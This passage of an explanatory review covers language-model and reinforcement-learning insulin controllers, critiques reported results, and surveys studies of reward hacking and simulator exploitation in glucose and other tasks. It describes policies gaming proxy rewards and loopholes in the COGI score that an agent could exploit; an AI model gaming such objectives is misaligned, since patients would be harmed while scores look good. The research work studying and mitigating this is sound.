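Sarkar takes the design of LLM-T1D's teacher, the controller that the language models copy, from *G2P2C* by Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues (2024). They found that a policy trained only for long-run reward still occasionally let glucose crash. They started from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one update can move the policy, and added two steps. In the first, the network learns to predict the patient's next glucose reading. In the second, which begins once its typical error is below 15 mg/dL, the network simulates several versions of the next half hour from each situation it has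 met, and training shifts the policy towards the first dose of the best version. They trained a separate network for each virtual patient on 800,000 five-minute steps, more than seven years of simulated time.

The text that Sarkar gives the student includes labels such as "rising rapidly". Fine-tuning makes the teacher's dose as probable as possible by minimizing

loss = −Σᵢ log P(token i of the teacher's dose | the situation and the tokens before i)

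This loss does not reward the student for a dose that is better than the teacher's. Yet Sarkar reports that both students, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, surpassed the teacher.

The table lists Sarkar's figures alongside the published results for G2P2C, which Sarkar's own comparison omits. All the controllers except basal-bolus treatment work without meal reports. A failure is a simulated day on which glucose falls to about 40 mg/dL or rises to 600.

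| Controller | Adults: time in range (%) | Adults: failures | Adolescents: time in range (%) | Adolescents: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus, with carbohydrate-counting errors | 69.78 ± 11.29 | 0.35% | 70.23 ± 12.52 | 0.00% |
| PPO (Sarkar's "RL Expert") | 69.12 ± 10.53 | 2.79% | 63.72 ± 13.95 | 4.93% |
| G2P2C (Hettiarachchi and colleagues) | 72.69 ± 9.53 | 1.62% | 64.33 ± 13.18 | 1.48% |
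| Student, Qwen3 8B | 71.30 ± 9.80 | 1.70% | 64.10 ± 13.50 | 1.60% |
| Student, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 73.50 ± 9.20 | 1.60% | 64.33 ± 13.18 | 1.48% |

Sarkar describes the teacher as PPO with the prediction and planning steps, but the teacher's figures exactly match those that Hettiarachchi and colleagues published for plain PPO. G2P2C, which includes those steps, did about as well in adults as the LLaMA student, so most of the student's lead comes from comparing it with plain PPO instead of G2P2C.

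The adolescent results are a bigger problem. The LLaMA student's row is identical to G2P2C's, including the standard deviations, and the accompanying indices of low- and high-glucose risk are identical too. Separate sets of random simulations would almost never agree so exactly. A note under Sarkar's table describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites G2P2C. The row is therefore not reliable evidence of how a language model performs. The basal-bolus figures also match the earlier paper, so Sarkar probably did not rerun the baselines. If so, the baselines were tested under different conditions, because Sarkar describes meals at random times, whereas Hettiarachchi and colleagues used three fixed meals a day.

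A student can in principle beat its teacher. Suppose in one kind of situation the teacher usually gives about 1 unit but, because its policy is partly random, gives 4 units one time in fifty. A student that always outputs its most probable dose will give about 1 unit every time. Sarkar gives a similar explanation, that writing doses as text smooths out the teacher's extreme ones. Smoothing helps only if the 4-unit doses were mistakes. If the teacher gave them because glucose was climbing in a way the text describes poorly, a student that drops them will do worse.

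The student may also have had advantages that the teacher lacked. A safety layer checks the student's doses, but Hettiarachchi and colleagues' PPO had none. Sarkar's example prompts also include the minutes since the last meal, although the results table lists the students as having no meal information. Running the teacher with the same safety layer, and the student without it, would help separate these explanations. Sarkar lists dose error and the rate of safety interventions among the measures of what is lost in copying, but reports neither.

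### What "formal safety verification" covers

In computer science, formal verification usually means a mathematical proof that a program meets some condition for every permitted input. Sarkar uses the phrase for a set of checks that run before a dose reaches the pump:

- The program estimates how much insulin is still active and cuts any dose that would take the total above a limit for that patient.
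- If glucose is near or below about 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, the program blocks everything except background insulin.
- A second program looks for a mismatch between the dose and the situation, such as a large dose alongside the words "glucose is falling rapidly". If it finds one, the pump returns to a preset background rate and alerts a person.

The first two rules are sensible and apply whatever the language model writes. But Sarkar gives no proof that they keep a patient safe, and they depend on the sensor. If the sensor reads 140 when the true value is 90, the block on extra insulin may not take effect. The reported failures are also hard to reconcile with the word "verification", since a rate of 1.6% is about one simulated day in 62, or nearly six days a year for each patient.

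Sarkar presents the checks as an answer to peer reviewers, who had objected to assuming that a controller is safe because it explains itself. The abstract of the 2025 workshop version, *Explainable Insulin Pump Control with LLMs for Type 1 Diabetes*, offers the explanations as a reason for trust and does not mention verification. In a human evaluation of 100 scenarios, more than 90% of the explanations agreed with the sensor data. However, the teacher never gives reasons, so the student has learned only to copy its doses, and the explanations it adds may have little to do with why the teacher chose those doses.

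### An agent with a pump and a notebook

Li and colleagues let the language model control a simulated pump. At each decision, the model receives recent sensor readings, the pump's records, estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active, and its own notes on the patient. It picks one action and gives a reason. It can give a dose, temporarily change the background rate, or suspend the pump. It can also prick the patient's finger for a meter reading, recalibrate the sensor, replace the infusion set (the tubing that carries insulin under the skin), give the patient sugar, or wait. In the full design, the model also sets the time of its next decision and chooses which events should trigger one sooner.

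The simulator, DiabetSim, models the equipment in detail, with eight sensors, six glucose meters, five pumps and ten insulin pens. It keeps a patient's prescribed settings separate from the patient's physiology, so the settings can be wrong for the patient. The simulated pump rejects an order that exceeds its dose limit or comes too soon after the last one, and returns the reason to the model. These checks catch orders the equipment could not carry out, but a dose within the pump's limits can still be too large for a 9-year-old.

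SweetBench, the test that Li and colleagues built on DiabetSim, consists of 212 tasks of 72 hours each. They wrote 32 scenarios and adapted each to between four and eight simulated people. In one, the patient takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises. In another, the pump silently delivers too little insulin while the sensor drifts upwards. Other scenarios involve alcohol, lost sleep, stress or recovery from illness.

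In the standard setting, the agent has to infer meals, exercise, illness and leaks from the pump's records and an imperfect sensor, without seeing the true glucose level. One easier setting gives it the time and carbohydrate content of each meal, and a second also gives it messages in ordinary language about plans and events.

### The COGI score

The 0-to-100 score that Li and colleagues use is a version of the continuous glucose monitoring index (COGI):

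COGI = 0.50 × T + 0.35 × H + 0.15 × V

H = 100 × (1 − B/15)

V = 100 × (108 − σ)/90

T is the percentage of time in range, B is the percentage of time below 70 mg/dL, and σ is the standard deviation of glucose in mg/dL. H and V cannot go below 0 or above 100. The published index uses the ordinary range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, which Li and colleagues narrowed to about 72 to 144.

Suppose a patient spends 70% of the time in range and 3% below 70, with a standard deviation of 40. Then H is 100 × (1 − 3/15) = 80 and V is 100 × 68/90 = 75.6, so the score is 35 + 28 + 11.3, or about 74.

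According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, the index's weights come from expert opinion, and the index takes no account of very low readings (under 54 mg/dL). The index is a reasonable summary of how a patient did, but using it as a reward would leave several gaps that a model could exploit.

The penalty for lows stops growing once a patient has spent 15% of the time below 70. A patient might be in range half the time, low 15% of the time and high the other 35%. If a policy turned most of the high time into low time, so that the patient was low 40% of the time, T and H would stay the same. Only the standard deviation could change the score, and the score might improve.

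H also scores readings of 69 and 40 nearly the same, although 40 is more than four times as bad on the risk index from the previous section. In the worked example, the 3% of time below range is about two of the 72 hours. If glucose were at 40 instead of 69 for those two hours, and the other readings averaged 130, the standard deviation would rise by about 1.6 and the score would fall by a quarter of a point. Less than half an hour more in range would offset that loss.

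The score has a similar problem with high readings, because 150 and 400 have the same effect on T. A patient who stayed at exactly 300 for three days would score 50, with no points for time in range but full points for avoiding lows and for steadiness.

Li and colleagues have not yet trained a model on this score, though they note that DiabetSim would support it. But the prompt already gives the agent COGI as its objective, so a capable model could look for these loopholes without any training. The results show no sign of this, as all five models they tested had a better H than OpenAPS, the strongest conventional controller.

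### A narrow lead over OpenAPS

OpenAPS is free software that uses sensor readings to adjust how much insulin a pump delivers. Li and colleagues ran it every 15 minutes. They ran each language model once an hour, plus up to six extra times a day in response to events.

| Controller | COGI | Time in range (T) | Avoiding lows (H) | Steadiness (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
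| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 | 76.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 | 79.2 |
| Basal-bolus with extra rules | 63.6 | 38.4 | 95.0 | 74.2 |
| Basal-bolus | 61.2 | 33.8 | 94.5 | 74.4 |

Only the agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat OpenAPS, by 2.3 points. Most of that lead came from its patients spending three percentage points more time in range, or about two hours over three days. The other four models lost to OpenAPS because their patients spent less time in range. Every model beat the two basal-bolus controllers, but these controllers calculate mealtime doses from reported meals, and they received no meal reports.

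Decision frequency complicates the comparison with OpenAPS. When Li and colleagues ran OpenAPS once an hour, as often as the agents, it scored only 63.2, much lower than Claude Opus 5.5. But running OpenAPS every 15 minutes instead of every 30 raised its score by 2.8 points, which is more than Claude Opus 5.5's lead. The simulated sensor produces a reading every five minutes, and Li and colleagues do not report a score for OpenAPS across the whole benchmark at that rate.

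There are other reasons to be cautious about the 2.3-point difference. The agent's prompt states the objective and recommends aiming for about 90 to 108 mg/dL where that is safe, while OpenAPS's dosing formulas were not written for this benchmark's narrow range. The agent can also order a finger-prick test or give the patient sugar, whereas OpenAPS's dosing core computes only changes in insulin. Li and colleagues report no error bars, and they built the agent, the simulator and the benchmark themselves.

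A background controller based on OpenAPS ran every five minutes in three scenarios, with a different pump and a faster insulin. The controller alone scored 71.8, 79.1 and 67.7, and the agent alone scored 80.6, 80.2 and 74.7. Running both together raised the agent's score by 4.6 and 2.5 points in the first two scenarios and made almost no difference in the third. Three scenarios are too few to be sure, but the combination may be more practical than either one alone, since a program that needs little computation can respond to every reading while the language model handles what the program was not built for.

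### What the notes and messages add

To test the notes, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 treat six simulated patients for seven days each. When they erased the notes every night, the average score was 71.1. Keeping the notes raised it to 74.4. When the model also reviewed each day's results and wrote a plan for the next, the score reached 78.7. Adding feedback on how well the model had carried out earlier plans brought it to 79.0.

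On the first day, when no notes from earlier days existed, average scores in the four conditions still ranged from 72.6 to 74.3, which gives an idea of how much they vary by chance. The final gain of 0.3 is much smaller than that 1.7-point spread. The gain from the nightly review is more convincing because it grew during the week. By the seventh day, the patients whose agent kept notes and reviewed them scored 85.6, compared with 73.9 for those whose agent started afresh each morning. None of the six patients lost points for lows in any condition, so the improvement came almost entirely from time in range.

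Information about the patient's day made an even larger difference. In a scenario with a leaking infusion set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.2 with no reports, 60.1 with meal reports, and 98.4 when messages in ordinary language were added. In an exercise scenario, the corresponding scores were 82.1, 96.3 and 97.9. With no reports, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added only 10.5 points in the first scenario and 3.7 in the second. Each figure comes from a single run, but the 38-point gain from adding messages in the leak scenario suggests that the model could control glucose very well when told what was happening, and that its main difficulty was inferring this from the readings.

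### A diagnosis found and forgotten

The agent succeeded at this kind of inference in some runs and failed in others. One of Li and colleagues' simulated patients, a 9-year-old girl, took insulin for breakfast, missed the meal and then exercised, while her sensor read too high. On the first morning, the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL. The agent pricked her finger, got a reading of 50 and gave her sugar. The next morning it remembered the faulty sensor and checked again, and on the third it cut her background insulin to 20% before her glucose began to fall. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

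An adolescent girl fared much worse. Her infusion set began to leak, so that only 15% of the insulin reached her body, and her sensor sometimes read too high. The agent attributed her weak response to insulin to unreported food or a change in her needs. Nearly 13 hours after the leak began, it replaced the infusion set, and delivery returned to normal. The leak came back on the second and third days, but the agent never replaced the set again. It kept ordering insulin instead, 60 doses in all. The girl spent only 11% of the time in range, and the agent scored 47.4, compared with 66.2 for OpenAPS.

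Of those 47.4 points, 35 were for avoiding low blood sugar, which was easy while most of the insulin was leaking away. The pump's checks rejected one of the 60 orders because it came too soon after another, but none of the checks tested whether it made sense to give so many doses with so little effect. The agent had the evidence it needed in its own records, since it had already seen a new infusion set solve the same problem.

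Neither Sarkar nor Li and colleagues claim that their systems are ready for patients. Sarkar calls the results "a pre-clinical simulation study" and plans to replay real sensor and pump records before any supervised trial. Li and colleagues write that the gap between DiabetSim and real physiology limits how far their results apply to patients. They plan to simulate individual people from their device records and check each simulated copy against records not used to build it. An agent could then practise on the copy before advising the person.

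## Experiments in which the reward measures the wrong thing

Several research groups have trained policies on rewards they knew to be faulty, to study reward hacking under controlled conditions. They treat the simulator as correct. Each run records two rewards, a proxy that the policy trains on and a true reward that training never uses, and the researchers check whether the two diverge. In the glucose experiments, which use simglucose's virtual patients, one reward measures the money spent on treatment and the other measures the patient's health risk.

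### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and dosing insulin. Some rewards included the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others replaced the goal with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of average commute time. One measured speed only near the point where cars merge.

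They then made the policies more capable and tracked both rewards. They mostly enlarged the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task. In some tasks they also trained for longer, allowed finer control of the cars, or gave the policy more pandemic test results. The more capable policies tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell with five of the nine faults, and with four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, small networks let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the average speed high but left the passengers stuck.

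The fifth case was insulin dosing, where the decline was not abrupt. Pan and colleagues trained the policy to minimize health risk but measured the true reward by the cost of treatment, because some patients cannot afford the safest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

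Most doctors would call that result a success. It counts as reward hacking only because Pan and colleagues had made cost the real goal. Later researchers instead trained on cost and judged the results by health. The rest of this section covers their version.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could flag a hacking policy without access to the true reward. At regular points in a run, their detectors compare the unknown policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy of moderate quality in the same state. They tried three detectors on 74 traffic and pandemic policies, but not on insulin dosing. They measured how often a detector would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that averaged the differences over a run scored 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another,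 which used the spread between the largest and smallest differences, scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a traffic task. These percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but none of the detectors was dependable across tasks.

### A cheaper policy that harms the patient

A hypothetical patient with three kinds of day shows how a policy that saves money can do harm. The costs use Pan and colleagues' prices and include emergency visits only for low glucose, with a 2% chance of a visit on each low-glucose day. The risk comes from the index described earlier, in which zero is best.

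| Kind of day | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin | Expected cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In range | 112 | 40 units | $12.80 | 0 |
| Low | 50 | 50 units | $43.00 | 22.5 |
| High | 400 | 5 units | $1.60 | 57 |

Under ordinary treatment, 90% of days are in range, 9% are low and 1% are high. The average cost is $15.41 a day and the average risk is 2.6. Cost looks like a sensible guide to health here, because expensive days tend to be dangerous ones (the correlation between cost and risk is 0.65).

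A policy trained to minimize cost gives 5 units every day, keeping the patient at 400 mg/dL at a cost of $1.60, with an average risk of 57. The correlation was real, but it came from the low days. Ordinary treatment produced too few high days to show that the cheapest days were also the worst.

### A definition based on a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this pattern. They start from a reference policy, such as existing practice. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

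J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref)

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins for the true reward. For example, optimizing the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would call that reward hacking. The comparison with the reference policy sets a threshold, so a merely imperfect policy does not count as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues had proposed a stricter test in 2022, under which a proxy was safe only if raising it could never lower the true reward. They found that essentially only a rescaled copy of the true reward could pass.

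The invented patient meets the definition because r is 0.65 and the risk rises from 2.6 to 57. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on glucose control, traffic control, pandemic restrictions, a small grid world and a chatbot. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the reference policy's level.

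### Staying near familiar states

Their remedy is to penalize a policy for spending its time differently from the reference policy. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted as usual, and let μ_ref(s, a) be the same share for the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

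It is zero when the two policies divide their time identically, and it becomes very large when the new policy spends much of its time where the reference policy seldom goes. Training then maximizes

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

where σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues derive this objective from a theorem, which holds for any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits:

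(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved, even though nobody has measured it for the new policy.

For the invented patient, σ_proxy is $8.75 and λ is 6.65. In the table, each kind of day counts as one combination of state and action. The table also includes a careful policy that turns every low day into a day in range.

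| Policy | Cost per day | Average risk | Penalty | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment | 15.41 | 2.6 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Careful: no low days | 12.69 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 14.8 |
| 5 units every day | 1.60 | 57 | 66.2 | 67.8 |

On cost alone, 5 units a day is the best choice. With the penalty added, the careful policy has the lowest total and the dangerous one has by far the highest. The theorem guarantees that the careful policy lowers the average risk by at least 0.9, and it actually lowers it by 2.0.

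Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, for instance in GRPO. But that penalty compares action probabilities rather than visits, and it can fail badly over a long treatment. A simulated glucose run lasts 20 days and contains 5,760 dosing decisions. If a policy trims each dose slightly, the reference policy might well have chosen the same amounts, so the penalty at each step is small. But the missing insulin adds up, and glucose drifts far out of range. A penalty on visits compares the time spent at each glucose level, which clearly differs between the two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty on action probabilities can provide a guarantee like theirs for treatments with many steps. When a chatbot gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

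They also prefer chi-squared divergence to the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy visits a state. In the example, giving 5 units every day produces a KL divergence of 4.6 and a √χ² of 9.9. If 5-unit days were ten times rarer under ordinary treatment, the KL divergence would rise only to 6.9, but √χ² would reach 31.6.

In the glucose experiments, the true reward is a negative risk score, so values closer to zero are better. The values reported are medians over five training runs, in thousands.

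| What the policy trained on | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Cost alone | −599.0 |
| Cost, with a KL penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| Cost, with a chi-squared penalty on action probabilities | −74.8 |
| Cost, with a KL penalty on visits | −48.9 |
| Cost, with a chi-squared penalty on visits | −47.6 |
| Health risk itself | −43.4 |

Training on cost alone made the score more than eight times as bad as the reference policy's. Penalizing differences from the reference policy's action probabilities prevented this failure but brought no improvement. Penalizing differences in which states the policy visited achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on health risk directly, even though the reward was still cost alone. Nearly all of that benefit came from comparing state visits instead of action probabilities, since chi-squared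 divergence did only slightly better than KL divergence.

The figures are somewhat optimistic, because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward that well would not need the proxy. The formula for λ offers a starting point, but it requires an estimate of r, so someone must judge the true quality of at least a sample of the reference policy's decisions.

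The method also has to estimate the ratio between μ and μ_ref. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by training a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The most important requirement is a reference policy that is already reasonably good, because the penalty holds the new policy near it. This is a modest requirement for insulin because conventional controllers exist, and the reference policy here was a network trained to imitate one.

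### Repairing the reward with human judgements

A penalty on visits leaves the faulty reward as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct it, by adding a learned term g to the proxy:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The method works in rounds. It trains a policy on the current reward, then pairs simulated runs from that policy with runs from a reference policy. A person says which run in each pair is better, and a neural network learns a g that makes the repaired reward agree with these choices. The method assumes that a person prefers run A to run B with probability

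1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

so a difference of 2 in return means that the person picks the better run 88% of the time.

Many corrections could fit the same choices, so the training adds two rules. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, g should stay near zero. If the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, g should lower the worse run's score instead of raising the better run's, because raising it would teach the policy to copy the reference policy, including its mistakes.

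For the invented patient, a clinician would reject the run with 5 units a day, although it is the cheapest. If g subtracted 20 from the score of every high day, those days would score −21.60, and days in range would then score best, at −12.80. This single correction would be enough. The method best suits rewards like this one, which are broadly sensible but wrong in a few places.

In the glucose task, the proxy was the cost of insulin and hospital visits, and the reference policy imitated a few demonstrations by a PID controller. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced much better health scores than the alternatives, which included learning a reward entirely from judgements and applying Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty to the original proxy. The final policies also outperformed the reference policy.

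The method requires many judgements. Each glucose round pairs 39 runs from one policy with 39 from the other, for 1,521 comparisons. To save memory, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split the runs into thirds, so each comparison covers two records of nearly a week. A clinician who took one minute per comparison would need about 25 hours per round, and the policy has to be retrained every round. The researchers generated the choices from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than asking clinicians, and say that collecting so many from experts would have been prohibitively expensive. Real clinicians might also disagree with one another in ways that random errors do not imitate. In the grid world, performance fell when the researchers added enough noise that a pair previously ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time.

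The reference policy can be much worse than the one Laidlaw and colleagues need. Even a randomly initialized network worked about as well, because its runs serve only as a contrast. Running such a network is harmless in a simulator, but nobody should collect these runs from patients. But the proxy reward must contain some information about the goal. The repair failed when the researchers started from a random reward in the grid world.

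When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than they had during the repair, health scores eventually deteriorated. The comparisons had corrected the faults that earlier policies had exploited, and longer training probably exposed others. They recommend training for no longer than they did during the repair, but a developer who later switched to a stronger training method might run into the same problem.

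### Training against the worst plausible reward

Knowing that cost and health have a correlation of r under the reference policy does not determine the true reward, because many different rewards would have the same correlation with cost. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it.

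This sounds like a search within a search, but the worst case has an exact formula. If G is the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, then training maximizes

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

This objective differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' mainly in subtracting G² from the divergence. Improving the proxy at all requires some departure from the reference policy, and this version does not penalize that part. For the careful policy in the example, the guaranteed reduction in risk increases from 0.9 to 1.4.

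In the glucose task, Liu and colleagues set r, the assumed correlation, to 0.9. Their policy had a better worst-case return than one trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its true reward was competitive. Because their method maximizes worst-case return, this gain does not establish that the simulated patient was healthier. They chose 0.9 by comparing worst-case returns across nine values, without measuring the correlation. If the real correlation is lower, the true reward may lie outside the set of rewards used to train the policy, and the guarantee no longer applies.

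Liu and colleagues' method took about 37 hours to train on glucose on one graphics card, compared with 7 for the original method. Most of the extra time went into training the discriminator, which they found the original method had barely done. When they gave the original method the same extra discriminator training, it took about as long as theirs and its worst-case performance improved. So part of the benefit comes from measuring visits more accurately, whichever objective a developer uses.

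In the glucose task, the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy, and it identified no states that the reference policy had never visited. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have needed more training or been unable to detect rare events. Missing rare events would be a serious weakness for insulin dosing, because dangerous glucose levels are rare under a good reference policy.

### Were the proxies chosen to fail?

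We cannot estimate from these experiments how often an ordinary, carefully designed medical reward would go wrong, because the researchers picked proxies that they expected to fail and in some cases adjusted the experiment to make sure they did. No sensible manufacturer, for example, would program an insulin pump to save money and ignore the patient's health. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened the training to save time, but checked that the original proxy still led to reward hacking. In the grid world, they started from random policies because they saw no hacking otherwise.

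These experiments do show that checking a proxy against existing practice is not enough. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were usually positively correlated, even when training on the proxy lowered the true reward. A strong correlation did help, since the most closely correlated pairs did not lead to hacking, and four of the nine faults did no damage. But a designer who tested the cost proxy on the reference policy's decisions would have found a positive correlation and no warning of what training would do.

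Outside simulators, designers have also used cost as a proxy for health. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future spending as a measure of medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system spent less on them than on other patients who were equally ill. The algorithm did not learn by trial and error, but its designers made a similar substitution in good faith.

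The "true" reward in the glucose experiments is also a formula for risk, and a policy could score well on it while leaving the patient exhausted by constant alarms or afraid to exercise. The fault in these experiments is also unusually easy to see, since any clinician would object to a patient held at 400 mg/dL. The fault in Sarkar's reward, which gives a reading of 60 a higher score than one of 260, would be harder to notice, because a policy that occasionally let glucose fall to 60 could still produce records that looked like good control.

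## What happens when the simulator is wrong about patients

The simulator that left out insulin's late effect ranked the insulin adviser's fast plan above the steady one, even though the reward was sound. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* analyzes such reversals mathematically and examines when a designer can rule them out.

### Two policies in the wrong order

Let J_real(π) be the expected return of a policy π with real patients, and J_sim(π) its expected return in the simulator, both under the same reward. The simulator is exploitable if, for some pair of policies A and B,

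J_sim(A) > J_sim(B) but J_real(A) < J_real(B).

Reward hacking has the same form, except that the patients stay the same and the reward differs:

J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) but J_true(A) < J_true(B).

The second definition, from Skalse and colleagues, covers any pair of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, whereas the definition based on correlated proxies covers only an optimized policy that does worse than existing practice. Both definitions concern how the simulator ranks policies, so it could misestimate every return and do no harm if the ranking were still correct.

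The main theorem has four conditions:

- The numbers of possible states and treatments are finite.
- The set of policies contains an open region, meaning that a designer can nudge the probability of each treatment in each state slightly up or down and still have a policy in the set.
- Returns differ between policies, both in the simulator and in reality.
- The simulator and reality do not rank all the policies identically.

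Under these conditions, the simulator reverses the order of at least one pair of policies. The last condition assumes only that the simulator's ranking differs from the true one, which could happen if the simulator gave two policies the same score when one is better. Such a tie would lose information without favouring the worse policy. The theorem shows that a simulator that produces such ties also reverses some other pair.

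Restricting training to good policies does not help, since the theorem also holds within the set of nearly optimal policies. The theorem does not cover a short list of fixed protocols, which don't allow small adjustments. For such lists, Skalse and colleagues had shown that an imperfect but safe proxy reward almost always exists. The new paper shows that the same conditions do not guarantee an imperfect but safe simulator, and leaves open which conditions would.

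### Gradients that disagree

The proof is about small adjustments to a policy. Suppose an adviser has two settings, the chance of an extra dose after lunch and the chance of one at bedtime. In the simulator, raising the lunch setting by one percentage point adds 3 to the return, and raising the bedtime setting by the same amount adds 1. In reality, the lunch setting adds 1 and the bedtime setting adds 3. Each pair of numbers is a gradient, which gives the direction in which the return rises fastest.

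Raising either setting increases both the simulated and the real return. But if training raises the lunch setting by one point and lowers the bedtime setting by two, the simulated return rises by 3 − 2 = 1 and the real return falls by 6 − 1 = 5. The policies before and after this change are a reversed pair.

Some trade like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, so avoiding one requires the gradients to point the same way at every policy in the region. Expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so a pattern that holds throughout one small region extends to all policies. The simulator and reality would then rank every policy identically, which the fourth condition excludes.

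The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that training will lead to it. Training optimizes for the highest simulated return, and the policy that achieves it may also be the best in reality, even if the simulator ranks other policies in the wrong order. The reversal may also be too small to matter to any patient.

### How far ahead a simulator can be trusted

To deal with size, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε, and ignores a reversal unless the simulator prefers one policy by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. It also needs a measure of the simulator's worst error, δ. This is the largest difference between the simulated and real probability of any outcome of a single step, across every state and every treatment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed the tolerance as long as 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than the *safe horizon*

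H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards the return. It is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

With a tolerance of 1, the most reward a policy can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 gives 1 + 10 = 11 steps, and an error of 0.05 gives about 5.5. The table converts these figures into the four-hour steps common in sepsis simulations.

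| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon (steps) | In four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 | 17 days |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 5.4 days |
| 0.01 | 11 | 44 hours |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 22 hours |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 13 hours |

To prove that the formula can't be improved, the paper constructs a case that translates easily into medicine. Suppose a patient earns 1 point for every step alive. Drug A is harmless and drug B has a 1% chance of killing the patient at each step, but the simulator swaps them. At an effective horizon of 11, always giving drug B returns 11 in the simulator and 10 in reality, while always giving drug A returns 10 in the simulator and 11 in reality. Each return is off by exactly 1, which is the tolerance. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fox and colleagues used for insulin, the same error of one percentage point per step means that drug B returns 100 in the simulator but only about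 50 in reality.

### Why nobody knows the worst error

A developer would need to know δ to use the formula for a medical simulator, but could rarely measure it. The maximum covers every treatment in every state, including treatments no doctor would choose, whereas a test on past records measures average error on the treatments doctors did choose. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about sepsis, where records contain few examples of alternative courses of treatment. More records would not remove the influence of treatment habits that Liu and colleagues warn about. Each patient also receives only one treatment at a time, so nobody sees what another would have done. Filling these gaps by experiment would mean giving very sick people treatments their doctors had good reason to avoid.

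The measure is also extremely strict. If a simulator predicts a glucose of exactly 160 mg/dL and the true value is exactly 161, the simulator has given 160 a probability of 1 when its true probability is 0. That makes δ 1 and the safe horizon two steps, even though a clinician would consider the prediction excellent. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, so a developer would have to divide glucose into bands, but a prediction just across the edge of a band would still count as a complete miss. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly small errors add up than for certifying a simulator.

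### Eight "safe" algorithms on new patients

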